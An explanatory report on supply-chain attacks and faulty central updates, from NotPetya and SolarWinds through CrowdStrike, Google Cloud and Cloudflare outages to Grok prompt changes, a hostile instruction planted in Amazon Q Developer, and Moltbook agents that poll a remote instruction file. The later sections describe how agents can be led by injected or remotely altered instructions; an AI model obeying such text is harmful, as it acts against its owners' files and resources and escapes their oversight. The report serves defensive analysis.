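Public transparency logs make it harder for a thief to use a stolen key in secret. A transparency log accepts new entries, but nobody can change or remove old ones unnoticed. The operator regularly publishes a hash that depends on every entry so far, so an altered log no longer matches the hashes already published. If a program installs only files that appear in the log, an attacker has to publish a malicious file where the key's owner can see it. This makes it harder to send one victim a version that nobody else receives. The log helps only if somebody reads it, and the malicious entry may appear just minutes before the first installation.

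The Sigstore project runs a log of this kind and also frees developers from guarding a signing key for years. A build service such as GitHub Actions proves its identity, receives a certificate for a short-lived key, and signs with that key. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI uses this method for attestations, signed statements that tie a package's name and hash to the place that produced it. An attacker has no long-lived key to steal, but can still obtain a valid attestation by taking over the project's build service.

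Adoption of TUF has been slow. Python's *PEP 458* sets out how PyPI could use it, but EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024) noted that the plan was still not in production a decade after it was written. One obstacle is download size. *Mercury* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos, 2017) calculated that on large public repositories, the existing protections against replay would make each user download signed lists totalling two to three times the size of an average package.

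Some maintainers also doubted that TUF addressed the right problem. In the public discussion of *PEP 458*, one participant who followed Microsoft's tracking of attacks knew of no case of tampering with PyPI's storage that TUF would detect, but said people uploaded malicious packages through ordinary accounts every day. This is a good argument for addressing malicious uploads first, but a weaker one for dismissing the risk of a break-in at PyPI itself, which would be rare but could affect every project at once.

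Attestations spread faster because PyPI made them automatic for projects that already published through a supported build service. Sigstore counted more than 20,000 on PyPI soon after they launched in late 2024, when just over 5% of the 360 most popular projects were publishing them. TUF's own Python package has one, which PyPI verified in September 2026. Newer adopters of TUF do not always require multiple signatures for every role. *Tool release metadata*, from the financial-software foundation FINOS, requires at least two root signatures for the official repository of the foundation's Morphir project, but only one for the list of files.

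### M.E.Doc and NotPetya, 2017

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that Ukrainian companies use to deal with the tax authorities. In 2017 about 80% of the country's companies had it, on around a million computers (Fortune, 2017). On 27 June that year attackers used its update system to spread NotPetya, malware that encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 to restore them. The ransom demand was a disguise, since the attackers had made recovery very unlikely even for victims who paid. US prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

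The attackers had prepared it for months. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found hidden code in three genuine M.E.Doc updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written this code without access to the program's source code. Ukrainian police said that someone had taken over a developer's computer, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian police seize computers that spread NotPetya*. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* found that an intruder also had an administrator's stolen login to the update server.

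M.E.Doc regularly checked its maker's server for updates. The hidden code, or backdoor, used this polling mechanism to fetch commands, sending similar requests to the same server every two minutes. A company monitoring its network would have seen its accounting software contact the usual address. The requests also included the company's official registration number, which let the attackers tell their victims apart.

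On the morning of 27 June the intruder logged in to the update server and changed its settings so that it forwarded requests to a machine the attackers controlled. Error messages show this forwarding from 9:11 to 12:31 UTC, and Cisco Talos saw no newly infected organisations before or after that period. The attackers then restored the original settings. Computers with the backdoor checked for commands every two minutes, so each would have checked about 100 times while the forwarding was on. As in the example of 10,000 agents, one polling interval would have been enough to reach every computer that was switched on and had the backdoor.

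Nobody has published how many computers received the 22 June update, so the million installations are only an upper limit. Ukrainian police confirmed that more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine were affected. Some of the affected computers may never have had M.E.Doc, because NotPetya also spread by itself inside networks. According to Microsoft (2017), NotPetya used flaws for which a patch had been available since March and, where those did not work, stolen passwords. International companies with offices in Ukraine were also affected.

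The first backdoored update had been out for 74 days when NotPetya made the problem obvious, and ESET published a description of the backdoor a week later. An earlier clue came on 18 May, when the attackers sent out different ransomware through M.E.Doc, but it infected few machines. ESET hypothesized that a routine update on 17 May, which did not contain the backdoor, had already replaced the backdoored version on most computers. If so, the company had limited the attack without knowing about it. A Ukrainian police chief said that anti-virus firms had warned the company about its security many times, according to an Associated Press report quoted by Tripwire.

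### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes a network-monitoring program called Orion. Customers gave Orion wide access to their systems because it needed that access to monitor them. Intruders were inside SolarWinds by September 2019, and possibly as early as January 2019. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In May 2021 SolarWinds was still considering three explanations for how the intruders first got in: an unknown flaw in another company's software, guessed passwords, or an employee the intruders had tricked.

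The attackers altered SolarWinds' Orion software before it was signed, so they did not need to steal the signing key. In January 2021, the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped with the investigation, described how malware on SolarWinds' build server waited for Orion to start compiling, substituted an altered source file, and put the original back afterwards. The code that SolarWinds' programmers saw and reviewed therefore remained clean. The company's normal process signed the finished program, and the backdoored updates went out from late March 2020 with a genuine signature.

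SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The intruders exploited only a small share of them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims, while SolarWinds later estimated that fewer than 100 of its customers had been hacked through the backdoor. The two counts may cover different sets of victims, because the intruders reached some by other routes. If the intruders exploited about 100 customers, that was roughly one in 180 of those that had installed an affected version.

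The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, then contacted a domain that the intruders controlled before doing anything else. This let them choose which organisations to pursue, and they left most of the others alone. The victims they chose had little reason to suspect a monitoring program.

The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, disclosed the backdoor on 13 December 2020, almost nine months after the first affected update. It had started investigating after staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. Microsoft and other companies then took over the domain, as defenders had done with botnets, and used it to switch off many copies of the backdoor. This did not remove the intruders from networks where they had already installed other tools.

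### What would have caught them

A signature check could not have stopped the Orion updates, because the signature was genuine. It is less clear how well M.E.Doc's updates were signed. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, lists attacks on software suppliers, and its entry *NotPetya* includes the signing keys among the things the attackers seem to have compromised. On 27 June, a better-protected key would not have helped computers that already had the backdoor, because the backdoor's orders did not pass through the program's normal update check.

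TUF would not have helped much either. Samuel and colleagues assume that a developer's internal processes are secure and treat them as outside their design's scope. Both attacks began inside the developer's company, and the malicious updates were also the newest ones, so version numbers and expiry dates would have led customers to install them. A threshold of signatures would have failed if each signer had only approved the finished file. A transparency log would have listed the backdoored versions as ordinary releases, and neither company would have had reason to question an entry for an update it had published itself. Even an attestation would have been accurate, because SolarWinds' own build server produced the file.

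A good defence for SolarWinds would have been to build the program on two separate machines and compare the results, which should be identical if both compile the same source code under controlled conditions. The intruders altered the program but not its source code, so a second build server would have produced a different program unless they had reached that server too. SolarWinds has since introduced parallel builds of this kind. The method might not have worked for M.E.Doc, because CNCF thinks the attackers had probably compromised the system that stores the source code. If they changed the code there, every build would have contained the backdoor, and somebody would have had to notice the change by reading the code.

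A staged rollout works when early recipients show symptoms. The last M.E.Doc backdoor did nothing visible for five days, and most Orion customers never saw any effect. If SolarWinds had sent the update to 180 customers first, and the intruders had picked their victims at random, about one of them would have been exploited, with a 37% chance of none. But the intruders chose valuable targets, so a company that tested updates on its less important customers would probably have seen even fewer signs of the attack.

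Customers could have limited the damage by restricting what the software could reach. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the backdoor, though it added that some agencies could not have worked that way. The same rule would have been harder to apply to M.E.Doc, whose backdoor received commands from the address that customers needed for genuine updates. Cisco Talos advised companies to keep such software on a separate part of the network, with only the access it needs. This could have kept NotPetya from spreading to the rest of the company, though it would not have protected the accounting computers.

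## 2024 and 2025: faulty updates that reached whole fleets

A software company can also do this kind of damage by accident. Between July 2024 and November 2025, CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare each sent out a genuine file that made its own software fail. As with the Orion updates, checks on signatures and version numbers would have let every file through. All three companies published detailed accounts of how their software failed, but said much less about their customers' losses.

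### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that organisations use to detect intruders on their computers. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An error there can stop the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor's code fairly rarely. Between versions, it sends the sensor settings files with rules that describe suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2024 that the company sends 10 to 12 of these updates a day. The 19 July update was meant to detect attackers misusing named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024).

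CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template for rules about named pipes that the company added in February of that year. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. A rule can compare a field with a particular value or use a wildcard, which matches anything. The test rules and the first four rules that CrowdStrike released, in March and April, all had a wildcard in field 21, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. One of the two new rules released on 19 July had a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

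Several checks could have caught this. CrowdStrike ran the file through a validation program before release, but that program relied on the template's definition, so it also expected 21 fields. Nobody tried the new rule in a real sensor first. The sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it. And CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers in one session, so the crash could not show up early on a small group of machines.

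CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it 78 minutes later. Computers that did not connect in that period were safe, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. But many of them did important work, and airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres had trouble. At the hearing, Congressman Eric Swalwell cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

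The corrected file could not help a computer that crashed before downloading it. Some computers recovered after a restart if they downloaded the file before crashing again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised using a wired network because it would connect faster than Wi-Fi. On other computers, someone had to delete the faulty file by hand, and an encrypted disk might need a recovery key first. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024) dates the first automated repairs to 22 July, three days after the crash. More than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back online was lower.

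CrowdStrike corrected the field count, made the sensor check the length of the list, and began testing every new rule before release. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to its own computers first, then to customers who have volunteered to get them early, and then to everyone else. Customers can also delay or refuse them. By July 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the sensor could detect that a computer was crashing repeatedly and automatically switch it to a safe mode.

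Swalwell reminded the hearing that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had also crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates in stages and adding a way to restore computers automatically to a working state.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents out computing power and storage. Before it carries out a customer's request, a system called Service Control checks that the customer is authorized and within quota. Service Control runs separately in each region, which should keep a fault in one region from spreading to others. But quotas apply worldwide, so the regions need the same policies, and Google copied every policy change to all of them almost instantly.

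Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report in full. On 29 May, Google added code for a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The code crashed if it read a policy with certain fields left blank, but no policy used the new check yet, so the faulty lines never ran and the rollout went smoothly. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system and reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

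The new code had no error handling, so a blank field stopped the whole program rather than just the quota check. It also lacked a feature flag, a setting that keeps new code off until engineers enable it for one group at a time. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

Google had built an off switch for the new check. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25, and finished applying it within 40. This response was fast, but the bad policy had spread within seconds.

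Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had to slow the restarts, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption to GitLab's services, which run partly on Google's. For about the first hour, Google could not post a notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost their alerts too. Google did not publish a count of the customers or machines affected.

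Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to roll out global data in stages, leaving time to notice errors. It also promised to keep new code off by default and to let requests through when a check like Service Control's fails.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, where they speed up traffic and block attacks. One Cloudflare product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. A list specifies which traits, or features, the model uses. Cloudflare regenerated this list automatically every five minutes from a database and sent it to its whole network.

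At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed access permissions in that database, and the query that built the list began returning duplicate rows. The list normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the 200 that the software on the servers had room for. The software stopped with an error, even though the list in use five minutes earlier had worked. Cloudflare (2025) called the outage its worst since 2019.

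Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots would then have turned away many real visitors. These wrong scores would have been much harder to notice on their own than the crash that the same bad file caused in the other version.

The engineers were changing the database in steps, and only the parts they had already changed produced the bad list. Every five minutes the network might get a good file or a bad one, so it repeatedly recovered and failed. This pattern looked like an attack, so the gradual database change made the faulty file harder to diagnose. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down at about the same time.

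Customers saw the first errors at 11:28. By 13:37 staff were confident the file was the cause, and at 14:24 they stopped producing new ones. They put an older file into the queue by hand and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything worked again by 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan published a month later, says the company's own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that had failed. When that product came back, the backlog of logins overwhelmed the page for most of another hour.

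On 5 December a different settings change took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare for about 25 minutes. The company had rushed out the change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

### Settings that skipped the staged release

All three companies already released their code in stages, but they sent out settings and policies everywhere at once.

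| Company | Release of code | Release of settings or policies |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Its own computers, then early adopters, then everyone; customers could stay one or two versions behind | All customers in one session |
| Google Cloud | One region after another | Every region within seconds |
| Cloudflare | Staff traffic, then a growing share of customers, starting with free accounts | 90% of servers within seconds |

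Meyers told the hearing that CrowdStrike had not treated these files as code because they were "strictly configuration information". The files did contain only configuration, but configuration determines which parts of the code run and on what data. At CrowdStrike and Google, the faulty code had passed its staged release weeks or months earlier, but that release had tested it only with the old settings. A settings or policy change then caused it to run for the first time, on every machine at once.

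The companies sent updates out fast because attackers change their methods quickly, and customers are less well protected while they wait for new detection rules. Cloudflare concluded in its repair plan that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

Written instructions for agents could easily fall into the same gap, since they look even less like code than a settings file does. Shared settings have already disrupted AI models too. Google Cloud (2026) reports that in February 2026 a configuration change to the safety filter behind all the Gemini models on Vertex AI, its service for developers, caused errors for almost two hours. A developer who had spread agents across several Gemini models to avoid a common failure would have had errors from all of them.

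### What a first stage of 100 agents can detect

Suppose the first stage of a staged rollout is 100 agents picked at random, and the operator continues only if no problems appear. If a fault has a chance p of showing in any one agent, the chance that it shows in at least one of the 100 is

1 − (1 − p)^100.

If a fault shows in 10% of agents, the chance that at least one agent in a random sample of 100 shows it is 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%. The chance falls to about 10% if the fault shows in 0.1% of agents.

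| Chance that the fault shows in one agent | Expected number in a fleet of 10,000 | Chance of seeing it among 100 | Chance of seeing it among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 99.997% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 9.5% |

CrowdStrike's fault belongs at the top of this table or above it. It appeared as soon as Windows reported activity on a named pipe, so a few test machines would probably have revealed it within minutes.

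The first stage of a staged rollout mostly misses faults that affect few agents. Missing such a fault matters little if at worst it crashes ten agents in a fleet of 10,000, but it matters more if those ten send confidential files to strangers. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.1% of agents, the first stage would need about 3,000 agents, which is 30% of that fleet and too many for a small trial.

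The operator also has to distinguish a faulty update from ordinary failures. If 0.1% of agents fail on any ordinary day, a group of 100 has a 9.5% chance of at least one failure, so an operator who stops at the first failure will halt about one good update in ten. Waiting for a second failure reduces these false alarms to about one in 200, but it also lowers the chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of agents from 63% to 26%.

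In practice, companies don't choose the first recipients of an update at random either. Cloudflare starts with its staff and free customers, who probably use fewer of its features than a large company does. Starting with them is sensible because a failure does less harm, but the first stage may miss a fault in a feature that only large companies use.

### Faults that wait for a date or a rare task

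The formula also assumes that the fault can appear during the trial. Google's code ran in production for two weeks without a problem because nothing had triggered the fault, and a first stage ten times as large would not have revealed it either.

Suppose an agent has a fault in a task it does once a month. If each agent does the task on a random day, watching 100 agents for one day gives a 97% chance that at least one of them reaches it. If they all do it on the last day of the month, watching on any other day will miss the fault, and the whole fleet will fail together on the last day. A fault tied to a particular date behaves the same way. Adding agents to the first stage does not help in these cases, so the operator has to run the rare task on purpose or test with the clock set forward. CrowdStrike now does something similar for its rules by testing every field with a particular value instead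 of a wildcard.

Longer stages catch more of these faults but also delay urgent repairs. For emergency changes, stages of a few minutes would be safer than none, because such changes can also be faulty, as Cloudflare's urgent security change of 5 December was.

A faulty change does less damage if it spreads slowly, even when nobody planned it as a trial. On 20 February 2026, as part of its programme to make changes safer, Cloudflare automated the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a badly formed query gave the program a list of all such customers' address blocks, which it began deleting. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that pace it would have finished in another two and a half hours. Restoring the last blocks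 took until late that evening.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished the programme. Most of its internal settings changes now go out in stages, and the system reverses them automatically if the network's health gets worse.

### Checks and fallbacks on the receiving machine

The sender's checks can share the sender's mistakes, as CrowdStrike's validation program did when it expected 21 fields. The receiving machine can better check whether a file is usable, because it has the code that will read the file. CrowdStrike's sensor could have compared the 21 fields in the rule with the 20 values it had and rejected the rule.

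Refusing a file only helps if the program then does something sensible. Cloudflare's software checked the length of the list, but crashed when the check failed. It should have kept using the list from five minutes earlier. Cloudflare now calls this "fail stale", and its systems do it wherever they can. If there is no earlier version, the operator must decide in advance whether the program should continue without the file or stop. Cloudflare would now let traffic through without bot scores, since a website that lets in some bots is better than one nobody can reach. For a file that lists what an agent is forbidden to do, stopping may be the better choice.

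A fallback is harder to build when the new file crashes the machine, because the crash stops the program before it can react. One solution is for the program to write a note to disk before it loads a new file and erase the note once it has run normally for a while. If the note is still there when the program restarts, it loads the previous file instead. The machine can then repair itself without contacting the server, which many of the computers crashed by CrowdStrike's file could not reach.

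Signed updates can make it harder to return to an old version, since The Update Framework rejects lower version numbers to stop attackers from reintroducing old flaws. A company can republish the old file under a new number, but only machines that can still connect will receive it. A machine that restores its own saved copy does not need to connect, but an attacker who can crash the new version might use this to force the machine back to a version with a known vulnerability.

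These methods work best for files with a fixed format and failures that a program can detect, such as a wrong number of fields or five restarts in ten minutes. A program cannot as easily detect that a well-formed instruction to an agent is a bad one. If the agent keeps running normally while it does the wrong thing, nothing triggers the fallback. Cloudflare's older software had this problem when it gave every visitor a score of zero.

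### Random delays

Once a server is working again, the machines that depend on it can bring it down by returning all at once. Google saw this in us-central1, and Cloudflare on its login page. The usual remedy, which Google's Service Control lacked, is randomised exponential backoff. After a failed attempt, a machine waits for a random time before trying again, and the longest possible wait doubles after each further failure. The randomness spreads out the retries, and the doubling reduces the load while requests keep failing.

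Suppose 10,000 agents lose contact with a server that can answer 200 requests a second. If they all return in the same second, they send it 50 times what it can handle. If those that fail all retry exactly ten seconds later, they overload it again. If each agent instead picks a random moment in the next five minutes, the server gets about 33 requests a second, well within its capacity, but some agents receive the repair up to five minutes later.

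Random delays smooth out a sudden rush, but they cannot make up for capacity that is missing for hours. In October 2026 a British Google Cloud data centre lost power, and its customers' work moved to neighbouring data centres and overloaded them. Waiting a few minutes would not have helped much, because the extra work would still have been there. Google's engineers gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity, and once power was back they gradually let traffic return to the failed site.

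## 2025: central changes to the instructions of AI products

The faulty files from CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare made software crash, which people notice quickly. In 2025, central changes to the written instructions of AI products also went wrong, but the software mostly kept running. Twice that year, bad changes to the chatbot Grok's instructions altered what it told people in unrelated conversations. In July, an intruder inserted a hostile instruction into a release of Amazon's coding assistant.

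Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anyone on the social network X can tag @grok in a thread, and the chatbot posts a public reply. The model first receives a system prompt, which contains xAI's instructions for how to behave, and then the thread. xAI keeps the system prompt on its own servers and supplies it with each request, so changing one sentence can affect the next reply in every thread without users installing anything.

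### The unauthorised change of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for Grok's replies on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy, according to the xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI did not name the person or quote the new wording.

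That day Grok began telling people about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. When a baseball podcast asked for statistics on the player Gunnar Henderson, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Someone who asked about another player's salary got a similar reply, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. *Grok is unpromptedly telling X users about South African ‘white genocide’* (Zeff, 2025) reported dozens of such replies. The conversations had only the system prompt in common, so this was a correlated failure with an unusually visible cause.

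The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI explained the incident late the next day. It said when the change began but not when it ended, so the altered prompt may have been live longer than the few hours in which people noticed it.

Grok's lecture on South Africa in a baseball thread was easy to recognise as a fault. When asked about the Holocaust that week, Grok also questioned the accepted death toll, as The Decoder (2025) reported, and xAI later blamed the same unauthorised change. This reply was harder to recognise as a sign of a changed prompt because it was on topic. A reader who saw only that conversation could not have told whether someone had changed the prompt or the model had made an ordinary error.

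xAI had been through something similar in February, when a prompt change led Grok to censor political material. Igor Babuschkin of xAI put that down to an employee who thought the change would help and had not asked anyone. After the May incident the company made three promises, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It would add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, since whoever made the May change had got around the existing review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

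### The old instructions that came back in July

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that runs before Grok writes a reply on X. The update restored instructions that the company had retired. Over the next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the chatbot on X after 16 hours, which would have been about 3 p.m. on 8 July. This timeline comes from the company's apology, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

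To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part at a time and see what changes. The company blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces from the statement. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to write like a human and be engaging.

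By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to prioritize being engaging over its core values and to reinforce whatever views it found in a thread, including hate speech, though none of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

The May change put one subject into unrelated threads, while the effect of the July change depended partly on what was already in the thread. This makes faults like July's harder to catch before release. If xAI had tested the update only on friendly threads about sport, the instruction to match tone might have produced only friendly replies. The content of the threads does not explain all of the Nazi references, though, since Engadget reports that some were unprompted.

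There are other possible causes. On the evening of 6 July, a day before the update that xAI blamed, the company added different lines to its published prompt. These instructed Grok to assume that subjective views in the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. The underlying model may also have contributed. xAI stressed that the faulty update was independent of it, but on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's political problems through the system prompt, and complained that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (post reproduced in Maginative, 2025).

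xAI's explanation is the most specific of these, and it rests on tests. But outsiders did not have the exact code and prompt, so they could not repeat them. The explanations are also compatible, because an instruction to be blunt and match the thread could do much more harm with one model than with another.

Correcting the instructions did not remove all the effects of the old ones. According to a company statement quoted by Willison, xAI later found that its new model, Grok 4, searched the web when asked for its surname and came across the "MechaHitler" meme. Posts produced under the old instructions had become news and jokes, which the new model treated as information about itself. xAI changed the prompt again.

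### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did begin publishing its prompts, and it published the change it made for the surname problem. But it had promised that the public could "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok", in the words quoted by the news site IT-Online. It broke that promise within two months. The line about offending people was missing from the history of the published prompts, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. xAI was updating the public collection by hand, and he suggested that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

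xAI's collection of published prompts was last updated in December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Either xAI had not changed any of those prompts for five months, which seems unlikely given how often it changed them in 2025, or it had stopped publishing the changes. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Still, xAI had disclosed more than most of its competitors. The institute found no published prompts for the deployed models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and even Anthropic's published versions leave out the descriptions of the model's tools.

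The promise about review is harder to check from outside. xAI blamed an "unintended action" for the July instructions, according to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update. Either the new checks had a gap that let the update through unreviewed, or someone did review it but may have seen only an ordinary code change, with no sign that it would bring old sentences back. When other code can add to the prompt, reviewers need to see the complete text that the model will receive, not just edits to the prompt file. The public also needs to see that text if publication is to serve as a check.

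xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. It disabled the chatbot at about 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after xAI noticed the problem. Switching off the replies before looking for the cause would have been safer. That evening, the company said it was deleting posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

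### The hostile instruction in Amazon Q Developer

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Programmers can install it as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. In July 2025, AWS released version 1.84.0 of the extension, which contained an intruder's code.

The intruder used a GitHub token, a credential that lets a program work with a project's code on the site. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the token was in the settings of the system that built the extension and had inappropriate permissions. The token let the intruder add code to the project, and the release process then included that code automatically. Unlike the SolarWinds backdoor, the added code was in the source code, so comparing two builds would not have revealed it. But the project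 was public, and a person reading the changes before release might have caught it.

The added code ran when the user started the extension. It was meant to pass a written instruction to Amazon's command-line agent, which can act on the user's computer. Nudge Security described the instruction as a threat to the user's files and cloud resources. But the code contained a syntax error and its call to the agent failed, according to Tenable's vulnerability entry *CVE-2025-8217*.

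The attack failed because the intruder made a mistake in the conventional code that delivered the instruction, before any of Amazon's defences were needed. A similar mistake in the instruction itself might not have stopped the attack. The incident did not show whether the agent would have obeyed the instruction.

AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in its customers' systems. This is the company's own finding, but the syntax error makes it credible, and anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 could check. AWS's first public account, on 23 July, was less accurate, saying that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that no users were affected. Two days later AWS revised the notice to say that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension. AWS did not say how many people had installed that version. The extension's total installs would give only an upper limit,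 as with M.E.Doc's million computers.

AWS cancelled and replaced the credentials, deleted the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0, but it could not repair copies already installed from its own servers. It warned that the malicious code was still in every installation of 1.84.0 and asked customers to update, including those who had made their own versions of the extension. It also published the file's hash, which companies can use to search their computers for the bad version.

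### Hosted prompts and installed instructions

Grok's instructions are hosted on xAI's servers, while the instruction in Amazon's extension was installed on each user's machine. When xAI restores a good prompt, the next reply in every thread uses it. A corrected extension has to be installed on each machine, and some owners update late or never.

Suppose 10,000 people have a bad version of an extension, and each day a fifth of those who still have it install the corrected one. After one day 8,000 people still have the bad version, after a week about 2,100, and after two weeks about 440. With a hosted prompt, all 10,000 would get the correction at their next request. The daily rate of one fifth is invented, but some delay is hard to avoid when people have to replace software themselves.

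The delay also protects people, because anyone who updated directly from an older version of Amazon's extension to 1.85.0 never had the malicious code. Grok users could not stay on the previous day's prompt. Installed copies also leave evidence, so outsiders could examine version 1.84.0, but for the July prompt they had to rely on what xAI chose to publish.

Neither product was an agent that polls a server for its instructions. The Grok incidents illustrate how one central text can change behaviour in many unrelated conversations at once, and how quickly its owner can reverse the change. They provide little evidence about harmful actions, because the chatbot on X only wrote replies. The Amazon incident illustrates how an outsider can use a company's normal release process to deliver an instruction to an agent that can act on people's machines, but it does not show how such an agent would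 respond.

An agent that polls a remote instruction file combines the riskier feature of each system. Its instructions can change as suddenly as Grok's prompt did, and it can act on its owner's machine, as Amazon's command-line agent could have.

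## January to March 2026: OpenClaw agents and Moltbook's instruction file

In late January 2026, thousands of people told their agents to join Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people watch. Agents that joined were set up to repeatedly fetch a file from Moltbook's server and follow the instructions in it. Many of these agents ran on OpenClaw and could act on their owners' computers.

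Moltbook opened on 28 January and looks much like the discussion site Reddit, with communities, comments and votes. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built it with his own OpenClaw agent, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. He wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code".

### How an agent joined

OpenClaw's heartbeat already woke each agent on a timer to work through a checklist on its owner's machine. Moltbook's sign-up instructions added an entry to that checklist. Willison published the main parts of them on 30 January, and the process went like this:

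1. The owner sent the agent a link to a skill file on Moltbook's site, and the agent read it.
2. The agent saved copies of four files from the site on the owner's machine. They were the skill itself, a heartbeat file, a guide to messaging and a small file of package details.
3. It registered an account and sent its owner a link. The owner claimed the agent by posting on X.
4. It added an entry to its own checklist. If at least four hours had passed since the last Moltbook check, it was to fetch the heartbeat file from the site and follow it.
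5. After each check it recorded the time in its memory, so that a later heartbeat could work out whether another check was due.

The entry in step 4 pointed to the file on the server, not the copy saved in step 2. An owner who read the saved copy therefore knew what the file contained on the day the agent joined, but not what the agent would read next.

Most of the remote file's instructions were for ordinary social-media activity. Glama's *Moltbook*, a third-party guide, lists the steps: check for a newer version of the skill once a day, check private messages and the feed, consider posting, and notify the owner only when necessary. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *moltbook* (2026), a security audit of the skill, found that the heartbeat instructions also had agents download new versions of the files and overwrite their saved copies.

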